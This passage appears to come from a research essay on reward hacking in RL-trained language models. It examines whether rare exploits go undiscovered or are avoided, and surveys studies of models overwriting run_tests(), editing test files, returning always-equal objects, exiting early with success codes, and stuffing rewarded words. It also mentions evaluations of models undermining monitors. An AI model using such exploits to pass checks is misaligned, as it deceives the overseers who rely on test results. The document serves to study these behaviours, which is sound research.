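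This explanation fits some of the problems better than others. In Absent Supervisor, wider exploration wouldn't have made the agent safe. The shortcut earns more than the safe route whenever the supervisor is away, so an agent that had tried both would still learn to take the shortcut in those games. The explanation is also uncertain for Boat Race. By the researchers' estimate, laps should earn more than twice as much as the loop, but Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove almost perfectly and earned only slightly more than the loop does. If laps really earn so little extra, the models might have kept looping even after discovering them.

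Island Navigation is a better example. The agent has to reach a goal without walking into the water, and it loses a point for each step. The smaller models mistook water for the goal, probably because both end the game. Training reinforced drowning quickly because it lost fewer points than wandering around. Reaching the goal would have earned about 45 points, but the models that never found it kept drowning. One run of the largest model did find the goal and scored close to the maximum.

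"Competence" may be the wrong word for what went wrong, since these models scored near the bottom before training. The study also had no agent without text pretraining to compare them with. Such an agent might have found the goal by chance or drowned too.

The same thing could happen in the invoice task. Suppose the rounding error comes from an odd setting in a configuration file that programmers rarely touch. The text-pretrained agent keeps rewriting the rounding function, which doesn't work, and eventually edits the tests. An agent with fewer habits might change the setting by accident and earn its reward without needing to cheat. The text-pretrained agent would then have the higher hacking rate, but blaming its character would be just as wrong.

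### Which exploits, and for whom

Alexander Pan and colleagues' MACHIAVELLI benchmark (2023) compared agents trained by reinforcement learning with language models in a single study, but the agents weren't matched, so it can't show what text pretraining contributed. A learner that has practised a task has had many chances to discover which actions are rewarded, whereas a prompted language model may have had none. A difference in their conduct could come from practice, ability, instructions or knowledge of language as easily as from their dispositions. The benchmark can still show how particular agents behave when reward and good conduct conflict.

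The evidence supports the claim that an agent's exploration prior affects which exploits it can reach, as well as how many. Agents without text pretraining have found bugs that decades of players missed. Text-pretrained agents can find loopholes in airline contracts and patent law, and both kinds can end up going in circles to collect points. The choice of tasks can therefore decide which agent looks worse.

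Suppose that both agents take an exploit half the time it comes up. In simulated physics tasks, exploits come up in 40% of the non-human-data agent's rollouts and 2% of the text-pretrained agent's. In office tasks, the figures are reversed. If the test is 90% physics tasks and 10% office tasks, the non-human-data agent will hack in 18.1% of its rollouts and the text-pretrained agent in 2.9%. If the test is 90% office tasks and 10% physics tasks, the two rates swap, even though both agents are equally willing to cheat in both tests.

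## How rare strategies spread during training

The argument from non-discovery also requires training to end before the text-pretrained agent finds the exploit by chance. Whether that happens depends on how long the agent takes to find the exploit and how quickly the exploit spreads afterwards.

### Waiting for the first hit

Let q be the exploit's base rate. Suppose for now that q stays constant during training and that rollouts are independent. Each rollout lacks the exploit with probability 1 − q, so N rollouts all lack it with probability (1 − q)^N. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

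$$P = 1-(1-q)^N \approx 1-e^{-qN}$$

The approximation is good when q is small, and it depends only on qN, the expected number of hits. In 100,000 rollouts, an exploit with a base rate of 0.000001 should turn up 0.1 times on average, so the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. With a base rate of 0.0001, it should turn up ten times on average, and the chance is nearly 100%.

The first hit takes 1/q rollouts on average. By default, Deng and colleagues used 256 rollouts per training step, which gives these waits:

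| Base rate | Average wait in steps | Chance of a hit in 100,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 39 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 391 | 63% |
| 1 in 1 million | 3,906 | 10% |
| 1 in 100 million | 390,625 | 0.1% |

Text pretraining can prevent discovery of the exploit throughout a run of this length only if it lowers the exploit's base rate to the values in the last few rows. A large reduction relative to the other agent isn't enough. In the earlier example, the text-pretrained agent's base rate was a twentieth of the other agent's, but at 0.0005 it would still produce about 50 hits in 100,000 rollouts.

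Only rollouts in which the exploit is possible count towards N. If one task in 100 has an editable test file, a run of 100,000 rollouts provides only 1,000 chances to edit one. But a long rollout can contain several chances. In one test in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, language models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier ones. Three models often needed several games before their first hack, and two others never hacked in this set-up. An agent that played only one game per rollout would have looked better behaved.

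### When the base rate falls

The formula assumes that q stays the same until the first hit, but training on honest solutions can lower it. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) shows that many common training algorithms reduce entropy, a measure of how varied a model's outputs are. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) reports that entropy fell steadily in three families of language models trained with GRPO, which compares the rewards of a group of attempts at the same task. An extra reward for unusual solutions kept entropy higher.

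To study how training reduces the variety of a model's solutions, *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) measured the probability a model assigned to 1,530 valid solutions to arithmetic problems after 25 and 275 training steps. The largest single drop was at the first number, which determined the kind of solution that would follow. When the researchers inserted a short opening into the model's own failed attempts, the model reached a valid solution 17.6% of the time. These results are evidence that training had made the model less likely to start other kinds of solutions but hadn't destroyed its ability to complete them.

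The same could happen with an exploit. As the agent in the invoice task learns to open the program file first, it may become less likely to open the test file, even though it could still delete the tests if it got there. If q changes from one rollout to the next, the chance of ever finding the exploit is approximately

$$P \approx 1-e^{-(q_1+q_2+\dots+q_N)}$$

Suppose q starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves every 2,000 rollouts. The sum of q over all rollouts never exceeds about 0.29, so the agent has only a 25% chance of finding the exploit, no matter how long training continues. With a constant q, it would almost certainly find the exploit within 100,000 rollouts. An agent can therefore miss an exploit permanently even if the exploit's base rate wasn't especially low.

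Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which works against the spread of rare strategies. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolated the penalty's effect using 190 mathematics problems that a model had solved either in all 512 attempts or in none. The rewards provided no information on these problems, so the penalty dominated the updates. The penalty may therefore keep a rare strategy close to its original base rate while an agent is failing or succeeding in every attempt.

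### From one hit to many

A hit changes the agent's behaviour only if it earns more than other rollouts in its group. If k out of G rollouts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, GRPO gives each rewarded rollout the advantage

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}$$

In a group of 16 rollouts, a single exploit has an advantage of 3.9 if the other 15 fail, 1.0 if seven of them succeed honestly, and about 0.26 if 14 do.

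If each rollout has probability p of earning the reward, all G rollouts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G, and the group then provides no learning signal. For an exploit with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 on a task that the agent can't solve honestly, that happens in 99.84% of groups of 16. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out that a model therefore learns least from the problems it most needs to learn from. They solve this by showing the model a few worked solutions first. The lack of a signal also keeps training from reinforcing an undiscovered exploit, but only until a rollout succeeds with it.

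Once a hit receives a positive advantage, the next hit becomes more likely. Suppose each hit multiplies the odds of the exploit by 1.5, starting from 1 in 10,000. The first hit takes 10,000 rollouts on average, the second about 6,700 and the third about 4,400. After 23 hits, which take about 30,000 rollouts in total, the agent uses the exploit more than half the time. The last 11 of those hits take only about 240 rollouts. Real updates come in batches, so the final rise would be less abrupt, and updates from other rollouts could undo some of the early gains. Even so, a long period with few hits followed by a sudden rise doesn't require any change in the agent's dispositions.

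In this model, an exploit that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to spread when the agent has to wait for each hit. Once every batch contains several hits, that wait disappears, and each tenfold drop in the base rate adds a roughly fixed number of steps.

A hit on one task can also make hacking more likely on others. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to estimate which programming problems spread hacking most. The solution they show for the top-ranked problem returns stored answers for three specific inputs and 0 for everything else. An agent rewarded for this on one problem can learn to try it on others, so rollouts on different tasks aren't independent after the first hit.

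### Planting a word

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measured how the base rate affects this process. In May 2026, the company trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, to write stories about an ancient forest. In each training run, the reward favoured stories containing a particular word that the instructions never mentioned. Each run used a different word and lasted 100 steps, with 128 rollouts per step.

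| Word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half of stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

By step 100, "Tuesday" was in 47.7% of stories and still rising. Prime Intellect found that each doubling of the base rate above about 1% saved three to five steps. We would expect the pattern to change near that rate, because a word with a base rate of 0.8% appears about once per batch of 128.

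The results below 1% are less regular. "Copper" and "ocean" took almost the same time, while "Tuesday" took more than twice as long as "copper". The base rates are also uncertain. All six percentages match whole numbers of stories out of 640, and 0.16% of 640 would be a single story.

A model has no obvious reason to avoid the word "Tuesday", so this experiment comes close to studying discovery and reinforcement without restraint. The word still took more than 100 steps to reach half of the stories. Researchers who trained for 30 steps and knew nothing about the word's history could have mistaken its absence from most stories for reluctance.

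Some of the delay may have come from the other changes the model had to make. Training on "Tuesday" shifted the frequency of nine other words by more than five percentage points, and "iron" rose by 20 points. Prime Intellect suggests that the model moved from fairy tales towards adventure stories, where a day of the week fits better. "Copper" fits easily into a forest story, as in a copper key, and training on it caused almost no such shift. Similarly, an exploit that requires an unusual approach from the start may spread more slowly than an equally rare one that fits into the agent's normal routine.

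Prime Intellect concludes that there is no rarity floor, meaning that no nonzero base rate is low enough to keep a hack safe from reinforcement. But even "Tuesday" was common enough to turn up about once every five steps, so there was a 98% chance that the model had used it by step 20. The experiment included no word with a base rate as low as 1 in a million. Such a word would have had only about a 1.3% chance of appearing at least once in the 12,800 rollouts.

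The claim is therefore well supported only in a small model, and only for base rates high enough to sample in a short run. Nearly any exploit has a nonzero base rate in a language model, but if that rate is one in a trillion, the chance of sampling the exploit in a run of 100,000 rollouts is one in ten million. For the same reason, *The Invisible Leash* (2025) describes some correct answers as effectively invisible in a limited sample.

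### How learnable the honest task is

Prime Intellect also varied the legitimate task that the planted word competed with. The model wrote short texts under requirements a program could check, such as using exactly five sentences and no commas. The total reward combined a visible score for meeting the requirements with a hidden reward for the word "silver".

| How the visible score worked | Visible score during training | Steps until half of texts contained "silver" |
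|---|---|---|
| Text had to pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counted | 1 from the start | 47 |
| Passing any one check was enough | 1 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The word "silver" spread most slowly when the model could steadily improve at the visible task. If the visible score couldn't change, only the word distinguished good rollouts from bad ones. This happened even when the requirements banned the hack by forbidding any word containing the letter "v". The visible score stopped improving, and the model turned to "silver" anyway.

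Each setting has only one figure, so the gap between 47 and 51 steps may be noise. The gap between 38 and 77 is more persuasive, though repeated runs would be better evidence.

The finding about easy tasks doesn't apply to every exploit. The planted word earned a bonus on top of the visible score, so it kept its advantage after the model had mastered the task. But in the invoice task, deleting the tests gives no advantage once the other rollouts all repair the function, so an easy task protects against that exploit.

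This creates another problem for the matched comparison. Suppose both agents find the exploit equally often and are equally willing to use it, but the text-pretrained agent is better at repairing programs. If eight of the text-pretrained agent's 16 rollouts earn the reward, including one that uses the exploit, the exploit has an advantage of 1.0. If the exploit is the only one of the non-human-data agent's 16 rollouts to earn the reward, it has an advantage of 3.9. The non-human-data agent will probably learn to hack sooner, and neither restraint nor non-discovery explains the difference.

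Instructions can also affect the speed. When Prime Intellect told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours, "silver" took off at step 41 instead of step 64. Mentioning metals may have made the word more likely to come up, despite the prohibition. Telling the model that it could optimise for any scoring pattern brought the takeoff forward to step 51. But in a model with 3 billion parameters, the same permission seemed to prevent the takeoff for all 100 steps, while the prohibition again sped it up. With so few runs, the effect of permission is unclear.

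### Overwriting the tests

Human writing gives a model reasons to object to tampering with tests, so that kind of exploit may not spread in the same way. In 2025, researchers built a coding environment in which the model almost never tampers with the tests at the start of training. The instructions mention that a function, run_tests(), will evaluate the solution, but don't show its code. If the model writes its own run_tests(), the environment runs that version instead.

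Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its attempts. With 256 rollouts per step, that is about one such attempt every four or five steps, almost the same rate as for "Tuesday". The model discovered the loophole and was hacking within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, it hacked in about 79% of its attempts at new problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but also supplied its own tests. A model trained without the loophole hacked almost 0% of the time.

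The original model hacked only 0.09% of the time, but whatever kept the rate that low didn't last long. A developer who had tested that model 1,000 times would probably have seen at most one or two hacks, and might have concluded that it was disposed against hacking. Removing every successful hack from the updates didn't completely stop the spread. Hacking still rose to 0.9%, apparently because the model kept making related attempts that counted as something else.

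Deng and colleagues used the same loophole in 305 of their 325 runs. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of rollouts contain a hack. A higher initial hacking rate didn't always lead to an earlier onset, which makes onset harder to predict. A model that rarely hacked at first could discover the loophole and quickly come to exploit it more often, reaching onset much sooner than a model that started with a higher rate.

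Onsets varied even between models trained with the same set-up. Deng and colleagues trained ten models with each of eight set-ups, then repeatedly used the median onset of five models to predict the median of the other five. The predictions were off by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% for one set-up.

The order of the problems also affected when hacking began. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to choose four orderings predicted to delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orderings than with four ordinary ones. Starting with easy problems led to earlier hacking than many alternatives, possibly because it grouped the hard problems at the end, when honest successes were rare. Generating more rollouts per problem could also make hacking start earlier, as we would expect if the model first has to find the exploit.

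This is consistent with Prime Intellect's findings. Prime Intellect changed the word and kept the model and training method the same, so its experiment could show the effect of the base rate. Deng and colleagues compared different models and methods. When an exploit already turns up every few steps, how quickly training reinforces it can matter more than its initial frequency.

The exploit that comes to dominate also needn't be the most common one at first. In their remaining 20 runs, Deng and colleagues showed the model some example tests and gave it full reward for passing those alone. Initially, the solutions that passed only the examples were often just incorrect programs. Programs that clearly stored the expected answers were much rarer, but they came to dominate training. A survey of what an agent does before reinforcement learning could therefore miss the strategy that matters most.

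### Exploits that did not take off

In some experiments, the agent didn't learn to use an exploit that was available throughout training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on general instructions and medical questions. A larger language model judged each answer against a list of criteria. A second judge added a bonus if the answer had a particular feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise, or a specific format. This gave eight combinations of task and feature.

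The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. It didn't learn to add blessings when following general instructions or to use the special format in medical answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that these behaviours were too rare in those settings and might have emerged with much longer training.

We can rule out inability as the explanation for the result with blessings, because Qwen3-4B gave them 98.67% of the time when the researchers asked directly. Aversion also seems unlikely, since the model learned to bless people with medical questions and has no obvious reason to object to blessing someone who wants help with a document. This is probably a real case of non-discovery, or at least of too few discoveries for training to build on. The explanation is less clear for the format, which the model managed only 66% of the time on request.

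For the six features that spread, Wang and colleagues compared each feature's onset with its odds ratio from the first 60 steps. The ratio divides the odds that a good answer had the feature by the odds that a poor answer had it, so a value below 1 means the feature was more common in poor answers.

| Task and feature | Odds ratio | Onset step |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
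| Medical questions, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| General instructions, format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical questions, certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical questions, blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| General instructions, certain words | 1.09 | 116 |

Onset here means the step at which the bonus began to make the total score diverge from the quality score and the feature became visible among high-scoring answers. Features that often accompanied good answers generally spread sooner, perhaps because updates that reinforced those answers also reinforced the features. If an exploit usually accompanies poor work, training on good work may suppress it at first. The agent could then look increasingly principled just before it finds a version of the exploit that increases its reward.

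Raising the bonus for certain words in medical answers from 0.3 to 1.0 also moved the onset from step 133 to step 70. But once the model had found the difficult format, a larger bonus didn't make it spread noticeably faster. The format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, whatever the bonus.

Larger models can also finish training without hacking. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) gave eight language models arithmetic puzzles, each with the file that checked its answer. A model could solve the puzzle, change its numbers or rewrite the check. After five passes through the training puzzles, only two of the eight models had learned to cheat.

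The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from o4-mini, about 1.2% of which happened to contain hacks. During the reinforcement learning that followed, most of the models that had previously behaved well learned to cheat, though some only to a modest extent, and Llama 3.1 8B still didn't. The fine-tuning may have changed the models' disposition to cheat as well as their chance of finding the exploit, so the result doesn't prove that they had behaved well only because they hadn't found it. It does show that their earlier good behavior was weak evidence of how they would behave after slightly different training.

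### How long non-discovery can last

An agent should find an exploit with a base rate of at least 1 in 10,000 during a run of 100,000 rollouts, unless training on honest solutions makes the exploit much rarer first. It probably won't find one with a base rate of 1 in a million in that run, but almost certainly would in ten million rollouts if the rate stayed constant. Even after the agent discovers an exploit, it may need to find it many more times before hacking becomes common. EleutherAI's Qwen models, for instance, were very slow to learn to hack when they weren't prompted to look for hacks.

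The premise that training ends too soon is therefore plausible for very rare exploits and short runs, but much less so for familiar exploits such as writing one's own tests. Experiments with small models and planted loopholes can't show exactly where the boundary lies, and most current agents have had far more training than any of the models tested. With enough rollouts, agents can routinely discover an exploit that was too rare to be found in a small experiment.

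If a run ends without hacking, we know only that the onset, if there is one, comes after the last step. Statisticians call this a censored observation. The same problem arises when a medical trial ends while some patients are still alive. Researchers know that those patients survived at least until the trial ended, but not how much longer they will live, so it would be wrong to record them as dying on the last day or to assume they will never die.

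For evaluation, Deng and colleagues record the final step as the onset for any run that never reaches it. This doesn't affect the median if more than half of the runs reach onset, but otherwise the median understates the true onset. For the set-up with the lowest learning rate, the simulator's median prediction and the prediction from five real runs both had an error of exactly zero, probably because most or all of the real and simulated runs ended without onset and received the same value. Leaving out that set-up would raise the simulator's average error from 11.3% to about 12.9%.

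Censoring can distort the matched comparison even if both agents are equally likely to hack eventually. Suppose researchers stop each run when the agent has mastered the honest task, which takes the text-pretrained agent 5,000 rollouts and the non-human-data agent 500,000. If each agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding an exploit on any rollout, the text-pretrained agent has about a 5% chance of finding it before its run ends, and the non-human-data agent has a 99% chance. Giving both agents the same number of rollouts removes this difference, but if the text-pretrained agent finishes without hacking, researchers still don't know when, if ever, it would have started.

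## Tests that tell or show the agent the exploit

When a run ends without hacking, researchers can reveal the exploit and see whether the agent then uses it. They don't have to extend the run and hope that the agent eventually finds the exploit.

### Information and permission

Researchers can give an agent information that an exploit exists, or permission to use it. In the invoice task, they might inform the agent that the test file is editable and that the reward depends only on the final test run. To give permission, they might say that the program is a throwaway exercise and that any way of passing the tests is acceptable. In the equation q = c × a, information should raise c, the chance that the exploit comes up, and permission should raise a, the chance that the agent uses the exploit when it comes up.

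Two agents in an earlier example both hacked in 0.05% of rollouts, one because the exploit rarely came up and the other because it nearly always declined. Suppose that information raises c to 1 and permission raises a to 0.9. The hacking rates would then be:

| Agent | No message | Information | Permission | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit rarely comes up (c = 0.001, a = 0.5) | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.0009 | 0.9 |
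| Agent nearly always declines (c = 0.5, a = 0.001) | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.9 |

Telling the agents about the exploit makes hacking 1,000 times as common in the one that rarely thought of it, but only twice as common in the one that declines to use it. Permitting them to use it has a small effect on the first agent and a huge one on the second. An instruction to look for exploits gives both information and permission, because people don't normally ask for things they would object to. Both agents then hack in 90% of rollouts, which shows that they are able to hack but not why either did so less often without the instruction.

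It is hard to tell an agent about an exploit without hinting that it has permission to use it. An agent told that the test file is editable might take this as a suggestion to edit it, as a human programmer might. If it then hacked the tests, researchers could overestimate how willing it was to cheat without approval. They could add that the tests must not be changed, but an agent that then leaves them alone may only be following the instruction. Trying several wordings of the same information would be safer than relying on one.

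Researchers also need to look at the rollouts between a hint and the first training update, which are the best evidence of how restrained the agent was. Reinforcement learning after a hint can turn even a strongly restrained agent into a habitual hacker. If the hint raises c to 1, an agent with an a of 0.001 will still use the exploit about once in every four batches of 256 rollouts, and each use can earn a reward. Qwen3-4B was hacking or trying to hack at about that rate before it learned to overwrite its tests.

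Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) built that test-overwriting environment for *Steering RL Training* and wrote prompts that nearly separate telling the model about the exploit from permitting it. An "aware" version of the standard prompt adds that any test function the model writes will overwrite the real one, without stating whether the model should write one. The model learned to hack within 200 steps with this version too, so its hacking didn't depend on misunderstanding what the function was for. But by then training had rewarded the exploit many times, so the result is weak evidence about the model's initial disposition.

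In a separate experiment, Wong and colleagues described the loophole in one prompt and explained that using it would make any solution count as perfectly correct. In another, they asked the model to exploit any loopholes it noticed, saying that the developers were checking the environment for faults. The first prompt mostly provides information, while the second provides permission and a reason to search. They used these prompts to make the model hack during training, then removed them to see whether it would stop, and the results varied greatly between runs. The same prompts would also be an easy way to test an agent's disposition before any training.

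### Equal success when asked

The Qwen models that EleutherAI found so slow to hack were working on djinn, a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type had its own faulty answer checker, and a secure checker with none of the faults was used to test whether a solution really worked.

Some of the exploits were trivial, such as putting a particular string in a comment. Others were hard for the best open coding models of the time. In one of the hard ones, the checker computed the right answer from the same inputs it gave to the submitted code, so the code could swap them for inputs with a known answer. Every problem description included a hint about the exploit, disguised as a specification, a log or an error message. For a later and larger version of djinn, built to estimate the probability of rare exploits, EleutherAI says the hints contain enough information to carry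 out the exploit.

EleutherAI first tried reinforcement learning, mainly with Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers gave the models either one attempt or several, with feedback on the first, and varied the mixture of exploits and the training settings. Hacking increased very slowly, if at all, unless they asked the models to look for hacks. They measured hacking by how much more reward a solution earned from the faulty checker than from the secure one. In one example run, this gap grew a fifth as fast as the models' reward. Even this gap overstated the hacking, because some of the faulty checkers had too few tests and passed honest attempts that had bugs.

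Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from the same family, soon learned to overwrite its tests in Wong and colleagues' environment, so we can't conclude that Qwen models are restrained. That environment had the same loophole in every problem, so a hack that worked once would work again. In djinn, each type of exploit covered an average of about 29 problems, and a model had to work out from the clue which type applied. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a general habit of hacking from one coding problem to another, but a model wouldn't need that habit to repeat a single hack in Wong and colleagues' environment.

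The researchers then switched to fine-tuning, which trains a model directly on examples of what it should produce. They fine-tuned four models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit, going through the examples ten times, and tested them on the other 13 types. Qwen 3 4B wasn't capable enough to be worth studying further. These are the approximate success rates that EleutherAI gives for two of the others:

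| Model | Asked to look for exploits | Not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 35% | under 5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 35% | 25% |

The matched comparison lacks the kind of evidence in the middle column. The two models did equally well when asked, so GPT-OSS wasn't hacking more often simply because it was better at working out exploits. If the models also thought of the exploits they could find when nobody asked, then GPT-OSS used about 71% of them and Qwen used less than 14%, which would mean that the models discovered exploits equally often but differed in their disposition to use them.

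But the request gave the models a reason to search as well as permission. Without it, Qwen may have read the clue as an ordinary error message and carried on with the problem, while GPT-OSS noticed what the clue implied. If so, the models could be equally willing to hack, and GPT-OSS would hack at least five times as often because it noticed exploits more often. Researchers could check this by explaining the fault in the checker without inviting the model to use it. If Qwen's hacking rate stayed below 5%, non-discovery would no longer be a good explanation.

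The models could also have found different exploits despite equal totals. If Qwen found mostly hard exploits and GPT-OSS mostly easy ones, the easy ones might be more likely to come up unasked, which would again produce a gap without any difference in willingness. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request, but there were exceptions. For example, neither model showed any ability to replace a program's functionality with a fake version until after fine-tuning.

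The fine-tuning also limits what the experiment can reveal about dispositions from pretraining. Both models had just been fine-tuned on hundreds of hacks, so the gap between them partly reflects how far this training generalized to unfamiliar exploits. EleutherAI speculates that Qwen's slower-changing tendency to exploit problems also explains its slow progress in reinforcement learning. That would be a difference in how the models respond to training, and a model can be slow to learn exploits without being averse to them.

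### Knowledge from documents

A hint in a prompt is in the agent's context while it works, unlike knowledge from pretraining, so researchers who want to imitate pretraining can instead use synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of articles, papers and blog posts that mention a fact, and the model under study trains on them as if they were ordinary text. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in 2025 to teach a model about exploits in its coding tasks. The model learned to use the exploits during reinforcement learning and then misbehaved in unrelated tests.

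Anthropic's models and training tasks aren't public, so Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open ones in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion. They first trained the models on about 70,000 documents describing three hacks. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, quit early with a code that signals success, or add a configuration file that interferes with the tests. They then trained the models to follow instructions in general, and finally used reinforcement learning on hard programming problems.

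Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers tested the models' knowledge and behavior separately. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the models mentioned the three hacks in 25–30% of answers, up from 0–7% before they had read the documents. On coding problems without hints, they hacked extremely rarely, and the original models never hacked. Most of the models needed some encouragement to use what they had learned.

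Golechha and colleagues conclude that the documents implanted knowledge of the hacks but little propensity to use them. The model may have shown restraint, or it may equally have failed to recall the hacks during the task. The encouragement doesn't settle which explanation is right, because it can remind a model of the hacks as well as signal approval of them.

The models then went through reinforcement learning in three different settings. The third was an accident caused by a misconfiguration:

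| What the models received | Olmo 3 models | GPT-OSS models |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Learned to hack | Didn't learn to hack |
| Description of the hacks in the prompt | Learned to hack | Learned to hack |
| Both | Learned to hack | Learned to hack |

The prompt described the hacks but told the models not to use them, so permission probably doesn't explain why the GPT-OSS models learned to hack with the prompt but not from the documents alone. More likely, the description reminded the models of the hacks during the task, whereas with only the documents they had to recall the hacks themselves. If so, the GPT-OSS models behaved well after reading the documents because they didn't discover the hacks, or discovered them too rarely for training to reinforce them.

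One reason for caution is that Golechha and colleagues trained only two copies of each model in the settings with documents. In the setting with only a prompt, the models learned to hack at most but not all strengths of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. We also can't attribute the difference between the two families to how well they remember documents, because OpenAI had trained the GPT-OSS models to be assistants before they read the documents, whereas the Olmo models read them before any such training.

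GPT-OSS discovered some hacks without being told about them in the experiments that used reinforcement learning alone, so its failure to learn from documents must depend partly on the tasks. A model's disposition could still affect how readily it explores in each setting, but its record can look quite different when the opportunities change.

Golechha and colleagues also kept the information fixed while varying the permission. They trained Olmo 7B with six versions of a prompt that described the hacks, each with a different ending. The endings included asking the model to hack, calling hacking okay, asking it not to hack, and calling hacking misaligned. The model learned to hack with every version, soonest when the ending favoured hacking. We would expect this if the model was somewhat reluctant at first and permission removed the reluctance. But they ran each version only once, and the onset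 of hacking can vary a lot between runs of the same set-up.

The amount of information also mattered. The researchers tried subtle hints, detailed explanations in English and complete code, and the detailed explanations led most consistently to hacking. An agent that doesn't respond to a subtle hint may not have understood it, so its inaction shouldn't count as restraint. To check whether it did understand, testers could ask the agent afterwards to explain the exploit, or ask a copy of the agent to carry it out.

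### Other effects of documents

Documents can also change a model's disposition. According to Golechha and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that their documents alone didn't make the model more misaligned. The documents in the reproduction did make Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B more misaligned, even before reinforcement learning, but not the two smaller models. To measure misalignment, the researchers tested, among other things, whether a model would undermine a system that monitors it or frame a colleague for breaking the rules.

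The results may disagree because the dose of synthetic documents differed. In the reproduction, the models usually trained only on synthetic documents at this stage, while MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried mixing in various amounts of ordinary text. But the original control doesn't guarantee that documents are harmless in another model. If hacking increases after a model reads about exploits, researchers need to find out whether c or a changed.

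Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, tested the effect on disposition directly. They wrote two sets of documents about Claude, Anthropic's language model. In one set, Claude often hacks its rewards, and in the other it never does. Both sets discuss reward hacking in general terms, with similar numbers of the relevant keywords, and neither includes any examples of a model doing it. The researchers then gave several models tasks such as writing a positive product review and judged whether they exaggerated or otherwise hacked the task. These are the hacking rates for the two most capable models:

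| Model | No documents | Documents where Claude hacks | Documents where Claude never hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

Reading about hacking can therefore raise or lower the hacking rate, depending on the documents' claims about Claude. This is a problem for a test that is supposed to provide only information about an exploit, because an article explaining that AI systems sometimes delete failing tests also gives the model an idea of how systems like itself behave. Hu and colleagues call their work preliminary. Some of the criteria for hacking were vague enough that an innocent answer could meet them, and two of the less capable models each failed to respond to one of the sets.

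The documents also changed how often the models reasoned about getting a high reward. In the XL model, this rose from 0.5% of responses to 7.3% after the documents where Claude hacks, and to 2.2% after those where it never does. The model also hacked less after the second set, so c may have risen while a fell. However, some of those documents claimed that doing what the user wants is the best way to maximise reward, and a model can reason about reward in that way without considering any exploit.

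Hu and colleagues also gave Haiku some simple programming problems together with the code that would grade its answers. Comments in the code told every version of the model about a flaw that let it overwrite the test function. The original model tried to use the flaw in only 0.02% of cases, compared with 0.09% after training on the documents where Claude hacks and 0.01% after training on the others. These low rates don't clearly show restraint, because only the model that had read that Claude hacks ever succeeded in overwriting the test, in 0.03% of cases. We don't know how many of the other versions' failures to try were due to inability or inattention.

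More realistic training as an assistant reduced test overwriting to zero or close to it, whichever documents the model had read, but the documents may still have mattered. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues had models read the documents and then trained them on helpful answers, after which the models showed very little reward-seeking. When they later trained the models in a toy environment that encouraged hacking, those that had read about Claude hacking became substantially more reward-seeking than the others. A check just before reinforcement learning could miss this kind of side effect.

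The documents also made the models worse at programming. This could increase hacking without changing a model's knowledge or dispositions, because an exploit has a larger advantage when the honest attempts in its group fail. To rule this out, researchers could train another copy of the model on the same quantity of similar documents that don't mention the exploit. They could train a third copy on documents that describe the exploit but not whether AI systems use it. Comparing the copies would help separate the effects of training on artificial text, learning about the exploit and learning that other AI systems use it.

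### Demonstrations

Researchers can also show a model the exploit in use. *Countdown-Code* shows how strong the effect can be, though its demonstrations arose by accident. When o4-mini couldn't solve an arithmetic puzzle, it sometimes cheated, and the cheating solutions stayed in the fine-tuning data because they passed the test. They made up only about 1.2% of the data, about 187 examples.

Khalifa and colleagues found that the models still hardly ever cheated right after fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, those that went on to cheat began within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 96% of its attempts in the final evaluation. It hadn't learned to cheat without the demonstrations. To check whether fine-tuning alone was responsible, the researchers removed the hacks from the data and repeated the training. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly.

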